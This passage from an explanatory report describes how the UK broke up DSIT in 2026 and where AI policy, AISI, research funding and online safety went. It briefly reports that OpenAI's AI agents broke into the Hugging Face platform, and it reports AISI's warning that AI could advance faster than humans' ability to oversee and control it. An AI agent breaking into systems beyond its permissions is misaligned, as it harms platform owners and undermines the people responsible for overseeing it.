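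Tom Skinner, a former special adviser, argued that this could make the AI minister more of a "first mate" than a "captain". The earlier arrangement at DSIT supports his view. Until July, Liz Kendall was a full Cabinet member with her own technology department, and Narayan was her junior. Now the person at Cabinet meetings who knows most about AI has no department, and the secretary of state who controls most of the AI budget has many other responsibilities.

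Technology companies were nevertheless pleased to see Narayan promoted. In ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*, Mark Boost, who runs the cloud computing firm Civo, said that direct access to Cabinet decisions showed that the government recognised AI's importance to the economy. According to Dods Political Intelligence's summary of a Financial Times report, one industry figure credited the promotion with preventing a wider "revolt" over DSIT's closure. Narayan had worked in venture capital and as Labour's head of technology policy before entering Parliament in 2024, so many of these companies already knew him.

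His appointment also meant that AISI and semiconductor policy kept the same minister when they moved. Staff who transferred to either of his departments therefore did not have to explain their work to a newcomer, which is often one of the slower parts of a reorganisation.

### The AI Taskforce

On 24 July, Burnham named Lord Vallance, who had resigned as science minister at the start of the week, as chair of the AI Taskforce. According to *AI to power change at the heart of government*, the Taskforce is to direct and implement the government's AI strategy and lead AI adoption across the public sector. The government modelled it on the Covid-19 Vaccines Taskforce, because that had shown what a unit with "clear accountability to the Prime Minister" could do.

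Narayan will lead the AI Taskforce, which reports to him and to Antonia Romeo, the Cabinet Secretary. Vallance, as chair, reports directly to Burnham. The Taskforce is based in the OPMC, as is Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State and one of the most senior members of the Cabinet. The press release does not say that the Taskforce reports to Haigh, but three days earlier Anderson had told peers that Haigh and Burnham would oversee the OPMC together, with Romeo handling operational matters.

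In August the Government appointed Ollie Ilott as the director general leading the Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). A director general is one grade below the official who runs a whole department. Both a minister and a civil servant therefore lead the Taskforce. This is normal in Whitehall, where ministers set the direction and officials manage the staff.

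| Person | Role | Relation to the Taskforce |
|---|---|---|
| Andy Burnham | Prime minister | Vallance reports to him directly |
| Louise Haigh | First Secretary of State | Hosts the Taskforce in the OPMC, which she helps oversee |
| Antonia Romeo | Cabinet Secretary | The Taskforce reports to her |
| Kanishka Narayan | AI minister | Leads the Taskforce, which reports to him |
| Lord Vallance | Chair | Chairs the Taskforce |
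| Ollie Ilott | Director general | Leads it as a civil servant |

Dods Political Intelligence warned that the arrangement could create "overlapping centres of influence" unless the Government made clear who controlled the Taskforce's budget, officials and final decisions. If Vallance wanted the Taskforce to concentrate on hospitals and Narayan preferred the tax system, Vallance could go straight to the prime minister. Narayan could argue his case as the responsible minister, and he would defend the result in Parliament, since Vallance is no longer in the Government. Romeo would have a say over the staff. People who get on well can make this work, and Vallance and Narayan had already been ministers together at DSIT, but the arrangement would be weaker if either of them left.

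The comparison with the Vaccines Taskforce also has limits. That body had to obtain vaccines that worked, and everyone could see whether it had. The new Taskforce's assignment, to "transform public services and unlock growth", is much broader, and much of the work depends on departments it does not control.

The Taskforce's remit was also mainly about opportunity. In the press release, Burnham talked about a new industrial revolution and Vallance about public services and growth. Narayan mentioned security in passing, and only one sentence was about AISI. On 23 July, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) had predicted for the Carnegie Endowment that Burnham would find it difficult to balance domestic priorities with an increasingly tense geopolitical environment. By the end of November, Burnham was talking about AI mainly as something that governments might lose control of.

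### AISI since July

AISI had close links to prime ministers long before it moved. It grew out of a 2023 meeting at No. 10 between Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). They told him that the pace of AI's improvement surprised even them. Sunak announced the institute that November at a summit at Bletchley Park. By the spring of 2026, while AISI was still part of DSIT, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also Keir Starmer's adviser on AI.

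Lord Tarassenko worried about AISI's momentum. He told the Lords on 21 July that a reorganisation takes about twelve months, which he called "an eternity in AI" and equivalent to three generations of the most advanced models. Anderson replied that the AI minister's presence in Cabinet would help the Government keep up.

In September the chair of a select committee complained to AISI that it had taken almost two months to respond to a request for a meeting, and had then offered a date when MPs were away. The committee needed evidence for an inquiry into AI, business and the workforce. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament", the chair wrote in a letter published by UK Parliament and copied to Narayan. The delay overlapped with the reorganisation, but the move is hard to blame because AISI may simply have been busy.

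AISI's access to models was a more serious problem. In June a minister told the Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations to have Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. By September the Financial Times was reporting that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about the report in the Commons, and Burnham acknowledged that AI posed "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

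AISI relies on companies' agreement to test their models. Moving it closer to the prime minister may make a company think harder before refusing, but it gives AISI no new legal power to require testing.

At the end of September, Leung gave up her full-time roles as the prime minister's adviser and as AISI's chief technology officer, for personal reasons. She became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The Cabinet Office's announcement, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), credited her with a leading part in setting up AISI and building its research. Narayan added that Leung had secured an AI agreement with Ukraine and helped to establish the AI Growth Zones.

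The Government said it would appoint a new prime ministerial adviser "in due course", but had apparently not named one by early December. The vacancy matters because, under the July design, a prime ministerial adviser on AI was to support the Taskforce, according to the fact sheet. Leung had also connected No. 10 to AISI's technical work, which a successor from outside the institute might not do. She still advises the Taskforce on security, so part of that connection remains.

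### The letter of 29 November

AISI's best-known act since the move is a letter its directors wrote to Burnham on Sunday 29 November, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). No. 10 published the four-page text the next day. Burnham read two passages aloud that afternoon to the Commons Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of the other select committees. He was answering Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, who had asked about AI systems that improve other AI systems. Byrne published the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

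The directors wrote that AI companies are now using AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They said how far this will go is highly uncertain. One possibility is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. They believed, with considerable uncertainty, that on the current course AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", with potentially significant harm. They wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

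Burnham told the committee that he wanted to draw "a line in the sand" and start an international conversation. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027, and he proposed to use it to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He set out four principles:

- People should be able to control AI at every level, notice when it goes wrong and intervene.
- Developers should be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
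- Independent experts, possibly working inside the companies, should be able to check how developers manage those risks.
- Governments should aim for the greatest benefit from AI while keeping powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

Byrne said these echoed a report on AI safety that his committee had published two weeks earlier. He was less sure that the companies would co-operate, and pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence. Burnham answered that he had talked to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in them had become worried and thought intervention was needed.

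AISI's new work includes publishing details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and to AI companies that want an independent evaluation. The Budget had put another £500 million into testing advanced AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but AISI's share is not clear from that total.

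The letter's warning reached the prime minister on Sunday and became government policy on Monday, but Burnham had been preparing the change for some time. He told the committee he had taken "considerable advice" beforehand, and he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday. He also asked AISI to publish the letter. It was probably part of a planned announcement rather than the cause of one, so the timing does not prove that the move worked. The letter does show that AISI's judgement matters to Burnham, who called the institute a "global asset" and credited Sunak with founding it.

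The page on AISI's website that carried the letter still described the institute as a research organisation within DSIT, more than four months after Burnham abolished the department.

### Which department owns AI safety and regulation?

Anderson had not answered this question from Lord Clement-Jones on 21 July, and a viscount raised it again later in the session. The viscount accepted that an AI minister in Cabinet gave the subject prominence, but thought the change also removed "a good deal of clarity". He asked whether the business department, the Cabinet Office or the minister himself owned AI policy. He also asked what the Taskforce would do that the departments would not, and whether it was there to make new policies or carry out existing ones.

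Anderson replied that the Taskforce would support the minister, who would "obviously have responsibility for the co-ordination and ownership of AI policy". Peers had asked which department would be responsible, but she named the minister instead. The viscount's last question was whether the Taskforce would direct the strategy or implement it. According to the press release on the Taskforce three days later, it would do both.

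The later documents are fairly clear about who is responsible for AI safety. AISI is at the centre of government, Narayan is its minister, and Burnham has taken a personal interest. The documents are less clear about regulation. Narayan's profile puts "AI strategy" in the Cabinet Office and "AI policy" in BIST, and does not mention regulation under either, so officials in either department could plausibly write an AI bill.

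Some of this confusion predates the break-up. In 2024–25 the official duties of the minister for AI and digital government included "AI regulation", the Intellectual Property Office and the Copyright Tribunal (*Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Digital Government*). When Narayan arrived at DSIT in September 2025, ten months before the break-up, his list no longer had an entry for regulation (*Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State (Minister for AI and Online Safety)*). But it hardly mattered then which minister had the subject, because one secretary of state was responsible for it regardless.

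Copyright is a newer gap. At DSIT, Narayan was still responsible for the Intellectual Property Office as well as AI, so he could at least consider the two together. Neither half of his current portfolio includes the office. The argument over whether AI companies may train models on copyrighted work involves technology firms, which deal mainly with BIST, and the creative industries, which deal mainly with DCMS.

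In practice, questions about AI regulation go to Narayan. Byrne wrote to him on 16 September on behalf of the business committee, which oversees BIST. Narayan (2026) replied a week later on Cabinet Office notepaper, so the committee got its answer from a department other than the one it oversees. He denied having written to Cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before, and referred Byrne to an article he had published in The Times. He wrote that the Government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The reply makes no policy commitment, but it shows that Narayan speaks for the Government on AI regulation.

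Britain has no general AI regulator or general AI law for a department to own, which is one reason nobody has had to settle the question of ownership. In May, ministers' position was that existing regulations already apply to AI "at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief. For example, financial regulators oversee a bank's use of AI, and Ofcom oversees a broadcaster's. The Government has also taken powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to deal with unregulated chatbots. It relies largely on voluntary commitments from the companies that develop the most powerful models.

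MPs have been pressing ministers to go further. In a September letter published by UK Parliament, a committee chair asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, in July. The chair also asked what developers had to report after such an incident and how confident the Government was in the tests developers run before releasing a model.

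Burnham's principles of openness and independent checking would be hard to enforce without legislation. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, expects 2027 to be hugely important for AI regulation. If ministers decide to introduce a bill, they will have to give it to one department. BIST has the AI policy brief and knows the companies. The Cabinet Office has AISI, whose staff understand the models. DCMS has Ofcom and the people who worked on the Online Safety Act, so it has the most recent experience of regulating technology companies.

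On 30 November Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. A Cabinet committee is a group of ministers who can take decisions for the whole government. It could decide which department handles a bill and settle disputes between Reynolds, Haigh and the culture secretary. It would not draft the bill, and its usefulness will depend on how often Burnham has time to convene it.

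### An example: one company and three requests

A British company that has trained a large model to answer medical questions might want the state to test the model for dangerous capabilities, invest in the company, and tell it whether it may sell the product.

A company that wanted its AI model tested would go to the AI Security Institute (AISI), in the OPMC. The company does not have to submit its model, and AISI does not have to accept it. If AISI finds that the model gives detailed help with biological weapons, it can tell the company and ministers, but it is not a regulator and cannot stop the company from selling the model.

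Requests for investment would go to the Sovereign AI Unit, in BIST. BIST also handles requests for research computing or a site in an AI Growth Zone. One peer told Anderson in July that Northern Ireland was the only part of the UK without such a zone, and presumed that AI now sat in the business department. Her presumption was correct for the zones but would not have been for AISI.

No department can give the company a general ruling on regulation. If its product counts as a medical device, the company has to deal with the medicines regulator, which is part of the health department. The Information Commissioner's Office deals with its use of patients' data, and Ofcom may be involved if it also offers a public chatbot. The company would ask Narayan what the law will require in two years, but there is no obvious place to ask about the medical textbooks in the training data.

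The company would have dealt with the same regulators before July, so the break-up has not made the rules more complicated. But AISI, the Sovereign AI Unit and the officials who worked on AI policy were all in DSIT then, and an official there could have introduced the company to each team. The company now deals with two departments for its first two requests, although it can still write to one minister about both. Finding the right office is mainly a problem for smaller firms, because large American developers have staff in London to keep track of who does what, and Burnham telephones their chief executives.

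### Closeness to the prime minister

Being near the prime minister helps most when departments disagree. AI policy often depends on departments with other priorities, such as health for hospital data or energy for a data centre's electricity. A junior minister at DSIT could only ask them to help. A minister who attends Cabinet, with a Taskforce whose chair reports to Burnham, has a better chance of getting an answer.

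The weakness of this arrangement is that its influence depends on the prime minister's attention, whereas DSIT had its own budget and secretary of state and kept working when the prime minister was busy with other things. Ball worried that Burnham, in trying to embed AI policy across government, might have spread it so thinly "that no one is able to grasp it". Dods Political Intelligence called the result "centralisation without consolidation", because strategy moved towards the prime minister while many of the people and powers needed to carry it out stayed in other departments.

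Narayan's joint post partly addresses this criticism by putting most AI work under one minister. That is more than was apparent in July, when Ball found it unclear how much of the work Narayan would oversee from day to day. The post does not cover regulation, copyright or the incubator, and the larger problem is that Narayan does not control the budgets. The Cabinet committee suggests that Burnham also saw a need for more co-ordination than the July arrangements provided.

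Evidence from the first four months suggests that AI policy moves faster and gets more attention at the centre of government, but the prime minister during this period became very interested in AI. AISI also had good access to Sunak and Starmer when it was outside the centre. A fairer test will come when the prime minister is focused on other issues and the AI minister has to persuade a reluctant secretary of state to spend money.

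Closeness to the centre of government also carries a particular risk for AISI, because its findings can embarrass a government that wants investment from the companies AISI tests. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes similar concerns about independence in the United States, where staff at the government's AI testing centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The British move was at least public, and AISI had less independence to lose because it was already part of a minister's department.

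The November letter is mildly reassuring on this point because it was blunt and is public. However, Burnham asked for its publication, and it made an argument he wanted to make to the G20. A prime minister who disliked AISI's next letter could keep it private.

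## Moving science, research funding and innovation to the business department

BIST took over science and innovation policy, which had accounted for most of DSIT's spending. It became the sponsor department for UKRI and several smaller research bodies, and took charge of emerging technologies such as quantum computing. The Investment Security Unit, which checks takeovers and other investments for risks to national security, moved to BIST from the Cabinet Office.

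### Where each body went

The Government did not mention most of DSIT's public bodies in its July fact sheet. Their new department became clear when the Government published the duties of the new science minister, Chris McDonald. According to his official profile, *Minister of State (Minister for Science, Innovation and Investment)*, he oversees UKRI, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, the Met Office, the National Physical Laboratory and the Intellectual Property Office.

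| Body or subject | Where it is now | Minister |
|---|---|---|
| UKRI, including Innovate UK | BIST | McDonald |
| Advanced Research and Invention Agency | BIST | McDonald |
| Met Office | BIST | McDonald |
| National Physical Laboratory | BIST | McDonald |
| Intellectual Property Office, Copyright Tribunal | BIST | McDonald |
| Quantum technology, engineering biology | BIST | McDonald |
| Semiconductors, robotics | BIST | Narayan |
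| Office for Life Sciences | BIST and the health department | McDonald |
| UK Space Agency | BIST | Not in McDonald's list |
| Investment security | BIST | Lord Sarwar |

The UK Space Agency stopped being a separate body in April, when DSIT absorbed it. According to its contact page, it is now part of BIST, though some forms may still refer to the Department for Business and Trade. Freedom of information requests still go to an email address at the old department. UKspace, the industry's trade body, welcomed the move in *DBIST a strategic opportunity for the UK space sector* (2026). It had argued for years that space is an advanced manufacturing industry and that governments should stop treating it solely as a science programme.

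McDonald's profile also shows where quantum computing went, which a peer had asked about in July. It is in BIST with the other emerging technologies, and McDonald and Narayan share responsibility for them all. The two ministers also split responsibility for the dispute over AI and copyright, because McDonald has the Intellectual Property Office and Narayan has AI policy, but Reynolds is secretary of state for both and could settle a disagreement between them.

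Lord Sarwar, who became trade minister on 23 July, is responsible for investment security, according to his profile, *Minister of State (Minister for Trade)*. BIST therefore both seeks foreign investors, through the Office for Investment, and checks whether their money is a threat. With both teams in one department, officials should be able to warn investors about likely problems sooner. However, a secretary of state who wants a large investment to go ahead is also in charge of the officials checking it.

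### The new ministers

Jonathan Reynolds took the oath as business secretary on 21 July, according to the Privy Council (2026). He had previously run the department from July 2024 to September 2025, and in that time produced the Industrial Strategy, which chose eight sectors of the economy for long-term support. The Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE), which lobbies for research, pointed out in *What does the new Government mean for R&D?* (2026) that UKRI already uses those sectors to set priorities for part of its budget.

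McDonald's appointment was more confused. His profile dates his post in BIST to 21 July and a joint post in the health department to 23 July. Times Higher Education's *McDonald seen as likely science minister amid reshuffle confusion* (2026) reported that BIST was still refusing on 24 July to confirm that he was the science minister, although a Labour Party account on LinkedIn had already announced it. CaSE (2026) welcomed the confirmation on 11 August, after three weeks in which researchers could not be sure which minister to approach.

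McDonald is a chemical engineer who spent 20 years in the steel industry and ran the Materials Processing Institute, a research centre in north-east England. He had been minister for industry since September 2025. In Times Higher Education's *Chris McDonald ‘will challenge researchers more than Vallance’* (2026), John Womersley, a former head of one of the research councils, expected McDonald to be harder to please than Vallance. Womersley called him "the sort of minister who needs to be convinced" and thought this might make him a more effective spokesman.

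McDonald is a minister of state, as Vallance was, but science no longer has a secretary of state with a department largely devoted to it, as it did under Liz Kendall. Diana Beech, the former DSIT adviser, told Times Higher Education that science would have two champions at Cabinet, the business secretary and the AI minister. But Reynolds, the business secretary, also has to represent many other subjects, and Narayan, the AI minister, covers only one part of science.

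### UKRI's budget

UKRI's budget for 2026–27 is £9.22 billion, 4.6 per cent more than the year before, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI’s annual budget to hit nearly £10 billion by end of decade* (2025). The old business department spent about £4 billion a year in total, so Reynolds took over a single public body with more than twice his former department's budget. Andy Westwood, a former ministerial adviser and now a professor at Manchester, noted that the merger would expand the resources available for the industrial strategy. Scientists could see the same figures as a warning, since most of the extra resources are research money.

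In July, Lord Krebs asked whether UKRI would cut basic research. Baroness Anderson assured him that the £9.22 billion would still be divided among three "buckets", according to Hansard. The three are curiosity-driven research, government and societal priorities, and support for innovative companies. UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* also includes a fourth category, worth £2 billion a year, for things all three buckets need.

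| Category (£ million) | 2026–27 | 2029–30 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven research | 3,653 | 3,638 | 0% |
| Government and societal priorities | 1,924 | 2,176 | +13% |
| Innovative companies | 1,638 | 1,945 | +19% |
| Enabling and strengthening research | 2,004 | 2,227 | +11% |
| Total | 9,220 | 9,986 | +8% |

The first category pays for research that scientists choose themselves. Most of it, £2.26 billion in 2026–27, is a block grant to English universities, based on the quality of their research. Another £815 million goes to researchers who apply with their own ideas. The second category covers problems the government selects, and includes £750 million over four years for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh. The third helps companies develop new products, partly through the Catapults, a network of technology centres. The fourth pays for training and shared facilities.

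Funding for curiosity-driven research stays flat in cash terms over the four years, so inflation will reduce its value, while support for companies grows by almost a fifth. The difference is partly due to UKRI reclassifying some university funding from the first category to others, and UKRI expects the total available to universities to rise. Still, research funding was already shifting towards industry before Burnham took office. DSIT introduced the categories in October 2025, nine months before it closed, so the merger did not cause that shift.

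### Ring-fencing and its limits

The general rules on public spending give research funding some of the protection of a ring-fence, which reserves money for a single purpose. The Treasury gives departments separate budgets for capital and day-to-day costs, and does not let them spend capital on day-to-day costs. It counts most research funding as capital, so Reynolds could not, for example, cut UKRI's grants to hire more trade negotiators.

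This rule helps less when research competes with other capital spending. If a steelworks needed a government loan for a new furnace, that loan could also come from the capital budget. Research funding would then depend on how strictly the Treasury separates it from the rest of BIST's capital budget, and on whether ministers were willing to defend a published cut to UKRI's budget.

The Haldane principle, which Parliament wrote into law in 2017, is another safeguard. Under it, ministers can set UKRI's budget and broad priorities but should leave the choice between individual proposals to expert reviewers.

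Ministers can more easily redirect money within UKRI. A minister who wanted more work on battery manufacturing could ask UKRI to prioritise it, and UKRI could pay for it by funding less research on climate adaptation, leaving the total research budget unchanged. UKRI describes its published allocations as a guide and plans to manage them "dynamically", so it has room to make such changes.

McDonald wants the government to give research more direction. In September he told the annual conference of Universities UK, which represents vice-chancellors, that he personally saw grant competitions as "essentially a value-destroying activity". UKRI plans larger and longer awards in its second category, and will give its programme teams more discretion over what to fund. McDonald argued that ministers would then have to set a "clearer direction around research priorities", and suggested defence, reindustrialisation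 and public services, according to *Chris McDonald sets out the government’s innovation priorities* (Salmon, 2026). Having fewer open competitions would mean fewer applications to write, which many researchers would welcome, but also fewer chances to propose research that ministers have not thought of.

### Budget decisions since July

In early October Burnham promised £1 billion through UKRI for "world-leading clusters", places where research and related companies are concentrated. The money was not new. McDonald told the Commons Science and Technology Committee on 21 October that it would come from a "reprioritisation of activity within UKRI". He ruled out taking it from curiosity-driven research, so it would have to come from the categories for government priorities and innovative companies (Salmon, 2026, *Where will the £1bn for world-leading clusters come from?*). UKRI will manage the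 money centrally and will not give priority to areas with mayors. McDonald admitted that some places would turn out not to have a cluster of national importance.

Burnham also promised to speed up the devolution of the Local Innovation Partnerships Fund, for which UKRI has budgeted £410 million over four years. MPs asked whether mayors could spend it on something else. Alexandra Jones, a director general at BIST, said the department intended to ring-fence it for innovation but was still discussing how. On 18 November McDonald suggested that more research money would go to the regions, and said these two plans "give an indication of the direction of travel", according to Times Higher Education's *Science minister hints at further devolution of R&D funding* (2026).

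Defence spending threatens the total more directly. In June, Starmer's government cut every department's capital budget by 1 per cent over four years to help pay for its Defence Investment Plan. In his Budget on 28 October, John Healey, Burnham's chancellor, cut another 1 per cent from the budgets for the last three of those years. *The Budget* (Coe, 2026) puts BIST's capital allocation at £62 billion over the four years and estimates that the two cuts will cost it about £1 billion. The Government is still negotiating some of the exact figures after DSIT's closure.

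BIST has few budgets outside research from which to make the savings. DSIT's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* gives the department's research settlement for the same four years as £58.5 billion. Most of that moved to BIST, so research must make up the bulk of the £62 billion. If UKRI bore the cuts in proportion to its budget, it would lose roughly £680 million, or just under 2 per cent of its four-year allocation.

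DSIT would have faced these cuts even without the merger. Jones told MPs that the reorganisation had not changed the research budget or the way UKRI's funding was allocated. DSIT would have taken its savings mainly from research, because it spent so little capital on anything else. The merger gives Reynolds somewhat more choice, since he could cut business schemes to protect research or cut research to protect those schemes. He told MPs in October that part of the defence money had to come from DSIT's former budget, but BIST has not said which programmes it will cut.

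Alicia Greated, who runs CaSE, worried that departments would find research easier to cut than large infrastructure contracts. She asked for oversight so that research "doesn't become a sacrificial lamb" (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to UK budget 2026*, 2026). But she was pleased that Healey had announced no major change to the structure of research spending.

Some researchers had wanted Healey to intervene over the Jodrell Bank observatory and other work that depends on the Science and Technology Facilities Council, a part of UKRI that is making significant cuts. He left those decisions to UKRI. Coe thinks that keeping ministers' decisions separate from UKRI's is an important principle, and that it is still being followed.

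### The argument for the merger

Ministers mainly argue that other countries profit from British discoveries. In his September speech, McDonald quoted Burnham as wanting to "put science in the service of industry" and listed British research, from antibody therapies to semiconductors, that had led to products commercialised abroad. He called every such case "a lost opportunity for us". In October he told MPs that the reorganisation would deal with this "long-standing issue".

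McDonald's job illustrates how the merger could help. Suppose a university chemist invents a better material for batteries. UKRI may have paid for the research, and its business arm, Innovate UK, can help fund a prototype. The Intellectual Property Office handles the patent. The British Business Bank can support early investment, and the Office for Investment can look for a larger investor before the company decides to move abroad. McDonald oversees all of these bodies. Until July, the bank and the investment office were in the business department and the rest were in DSIT.

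But science was in a business department for all but two of the years between 1995 and DSIT's creation in February 2023, and ministers complained about commercialisation throughout. This suggests that putting the two together is not enough. McDonald also wanted more from the Catapults, which the Government is reviewing, and better incentives for universities and companies to work together.

The argument about influence is more persuasive. Womersley thought other departments had come to see DSIT as "the department that advocates for science", a reputation that pleased scientists but did little to persuade anyone else. He hoped officials in BIST would challenge scientists' views more, so that the Treasury would take the surviving arguments more seriously. This would help most in a spending review, when the Treasury decides how much each department gets. The next one is due in 2027, and the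 president of the Academy of Medical Sciences expects it to be tight.

### The fear of becoming a junior partner

Paul Nurse, president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, responded on 21 July. He said it was essential that science be "in no way a junior partner" in BIST, and asked Burnham and Reynolds to support "the full science system", according to WebWire's *Changes to government science department*. He did not ask Burnham to reverse the merger. Reynolds had promised on the radio that morning that science would not be "a secondary issue".

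Others who saw advantages in the merger had similar reservations. Beth Thompson of Wellcome, a charity that funds health research, warned that science "cannot be relegated to only serving the needs of business". She hoped McDonald's joint post would bring more research into the health service. Young (2026) reports in *Science department scrapped, but business cheers Reynolds return* that Chris Hollowood, who runs the life sciences investor Syncona, thought a big department's backing could help, but would be concerned "if we are just diluted among other priorities". Business groups were more enthusiastic, mostly because they already knew Reynolds.

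University leaders became more positive about the move within days. When the plan first leaked, Adam Tickell, vice-chancellor of Birmingham, said universities did not want to be "a small cog" in the business department. Birmingham belongs to the Russell Group of research-intensive universities, which have the most to lose from a cut in research funding. On 21 July a peer told Anderson that researchers were upset and worried, and she agreed that the Government had to work on their morale. By 23 July Tickell felt "enthusiastic about the future".

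Times Higher Education attributed the change partly to a "charm offensive", since Reynolds had invited university leaders to his first outside engagement, and partly to universities falling in line with their "new paymasters". It also thought observers had made a strong case for BIST's influence in Cabinet. All three explanations are plausible. Universities depend on BIST for much of their research income, so their public enthusiasm is weak evidence that the merger is good for research. Their earlier alarm is not much better as evidence that it is bad, because they had not yet seen the details.

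Later events gave researchers some reason to worry about their standing. In September, Burnham reduced the number of Cabinet committees and abolished the one that covered digital policy, technology and science. This left no committee with a specific brief for science, according to Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026). The committee he announced in November is for AI. There is therefore no obvious ministerial group to settle a dispute between BIST and the health department over medical research, though McDonald's joint post makes such a dispute less likely.

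The same month, McDonald upset arts and humanities researchers by suggesting at the Universities UK conference that his job was to make the case for science while the culture department spoke for the arts. But UKRI, which he is responsible for, also funds arts and humanities research, including £39 million in 2026–27 for projects that researchers propose themselves. Hetan Shah of the British Academy, which represents those subjects, met him the following week. Shah said McDonald strongly supported all disciplines and wanted to "get to know" the arts, humanities and social sciences, according to Research Agenda's *Science minister “keenly aware” of pressure on university finances* (2026).

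### The business department of 2016 to 2023

The closest precedent for BIST is BEIS, the business department that held science from July 2016 to February 2023. Graeme Reid, who holds a chair in science and research policy at University College London, told Times Higher Education that research budgets were protected when science was last in the business department. UKRI and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency were both set up in the BEIS years, so a business department can evidently create research institutions too.

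BEIS may not deserve all the credit for the budgets, because prime ministers and the Treasury also wanted to spend more on research in those years. Brexit put Britain's place in European research programmes in doubt, and then the pandemic made scientists unusually important to ministers. Nobody can know how science would have fared in its own department then.

In February 2023 Nurse called the creation of DSIT "a highly welcome move", in comments collected by the Science Media Centre. A few weeks later, just after finishing a review of British research, he complained that BEIS had been a collection of different parts without "coherence", according to Research Professional News' *Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy was “collection of all different parts”*. BEIS covered energy and climate policy as well as business and science. BIST does not cover energy, but it adds trade,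 so his criticism could apply again.

Hillman's happier memories of science in the business department date from 2009 onwards. The department was also responsible for universities until 2016, when Theresa May moved them to the education department. Hillman dislikes this separation of universities from science, which BIST has inherited.

National spending on research is also a poor guide. It fell as a share of GDP between 2020 and 2023, almost entirely while BEIS was in charge, but companies do most of that spending, and the pandemic had raised the 2020 share by shrinking the economy.

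Ministers have changed even more often than departments. Luke Georghiou, a professor of science and technology policy at Manchester, counts 18 science ministers since Tony Blair took office in 1997, an average of just over a year and a half each. When DSIT opened, the neuroscientist John Hardy asked for "stable leadership rather than musical chairs". Vallance stayed for two years, longer than average.

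## Moving online safety, telecoms and data protection

DCMS took over telecoms, online safety, and policy on misinformation and disinformation. It already dealt with broadcasting, the press and youth services. It also took on GDS and digital identity policy at the same time.

Telecoms has caused the least argument. Ministers set policy and pay the broadband subsidies, while Ofcom regulates the companies. ISPreview, a broadband news site, saw no sign that the new ministers planned to change broadband policy. However, the move separates telecoms networks from other digital infrastructure, because data centres and semiconductors went to BIST. A company planning a data centre with a new fibre line now has to follow policy in two departments.

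### Lisa Nandy and her ministers

Lisa Nandy stayed on as culture secretary. Mann (2026) reports in *CMS dept regains digital brief; Nandy stays put* that some people had expected Burnham to promote her, and in a sense he did, by enlarging her department. Ball notes that she had received mixed reviews for her work at the department before it grew.

Nandy also seems to have inherited the legal office of DSIT's secretary of state. When she took office on 21 July, the Privy Council (2026) recorded her new title and added "Culture, Media and Sport and Science, Innovation and Technology" in brackets. Its record for Jonathan Reynolds has only "Business and Trade" in brackets, although his department received science. The DSIT office was a corporation sole, so its property and contracts apparently passed to Nandy, including any that concern research.

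Ian Murray, Nandy's minister of state, had been working for both departments since September 2025. According to his earlier official profile, *The Rt Hon Ian Murray MP*, he covered the arts, media and creative industries at the culture department, and public sector reform, digital ID, digital products and data policy at DSIT. Burnham kept him on, so he now answers to one secretary of state instead of two. Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* describes Murray as leading the whole department. Nandy leads the department, and the description was probably meant to say that he leads its digital side.

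Baroness Lloyd, another former DSIT minister, has a joint post in DCMS and BIST. Her profile, *Baroness Lloyd of Effra CBE*, lists cyber security and spectrum, the radio frequencies that phones and broadcasters use, under DCMS. She is responsible for space in BIST. Pairing spectrum with space is sensible because satellite companies need frequencies too. Stephanie Peacock kept the civil society brief she has held since 2024, and Vicky Foxcroft joined as a junior minister.

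It was less obvious at first who would take over online safety from Kanishka Narayan, but Nandy has since presented the main decisions herself.

### What ministers decide and what Ofcom decides

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to assess and reduce the risks of illegal content and of harm to children. Ofcom enforces these duties. Its job includes scrutinising platforms' risk assessments and requiring safety measures, Narayan said in a written answer in January (Parallel Parliament, *Internet*, 2026). Ofcom is independent, so no minister can tell it to fine a particular company.

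Ministers have fewer powers, most of which concern the rules. Suppose Ofcom wants platforms to do more about fraudulent advertisements. It consults the public and drafts a code of practice, which it sends to the secretary of state. The secretary of state normally lays the draft before Parliament but can direct Ofcom to change it on limited grounds, such as national security. Once the code is in force, Ofcom investigates any platform that seems to be breaking its duties and decides the penalty. The only change since July is that the draft goes to Nandy instead of Liz Kendall.

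| Task | Before July 2026 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Draft codes of practice | Ofcom | Ofcom |
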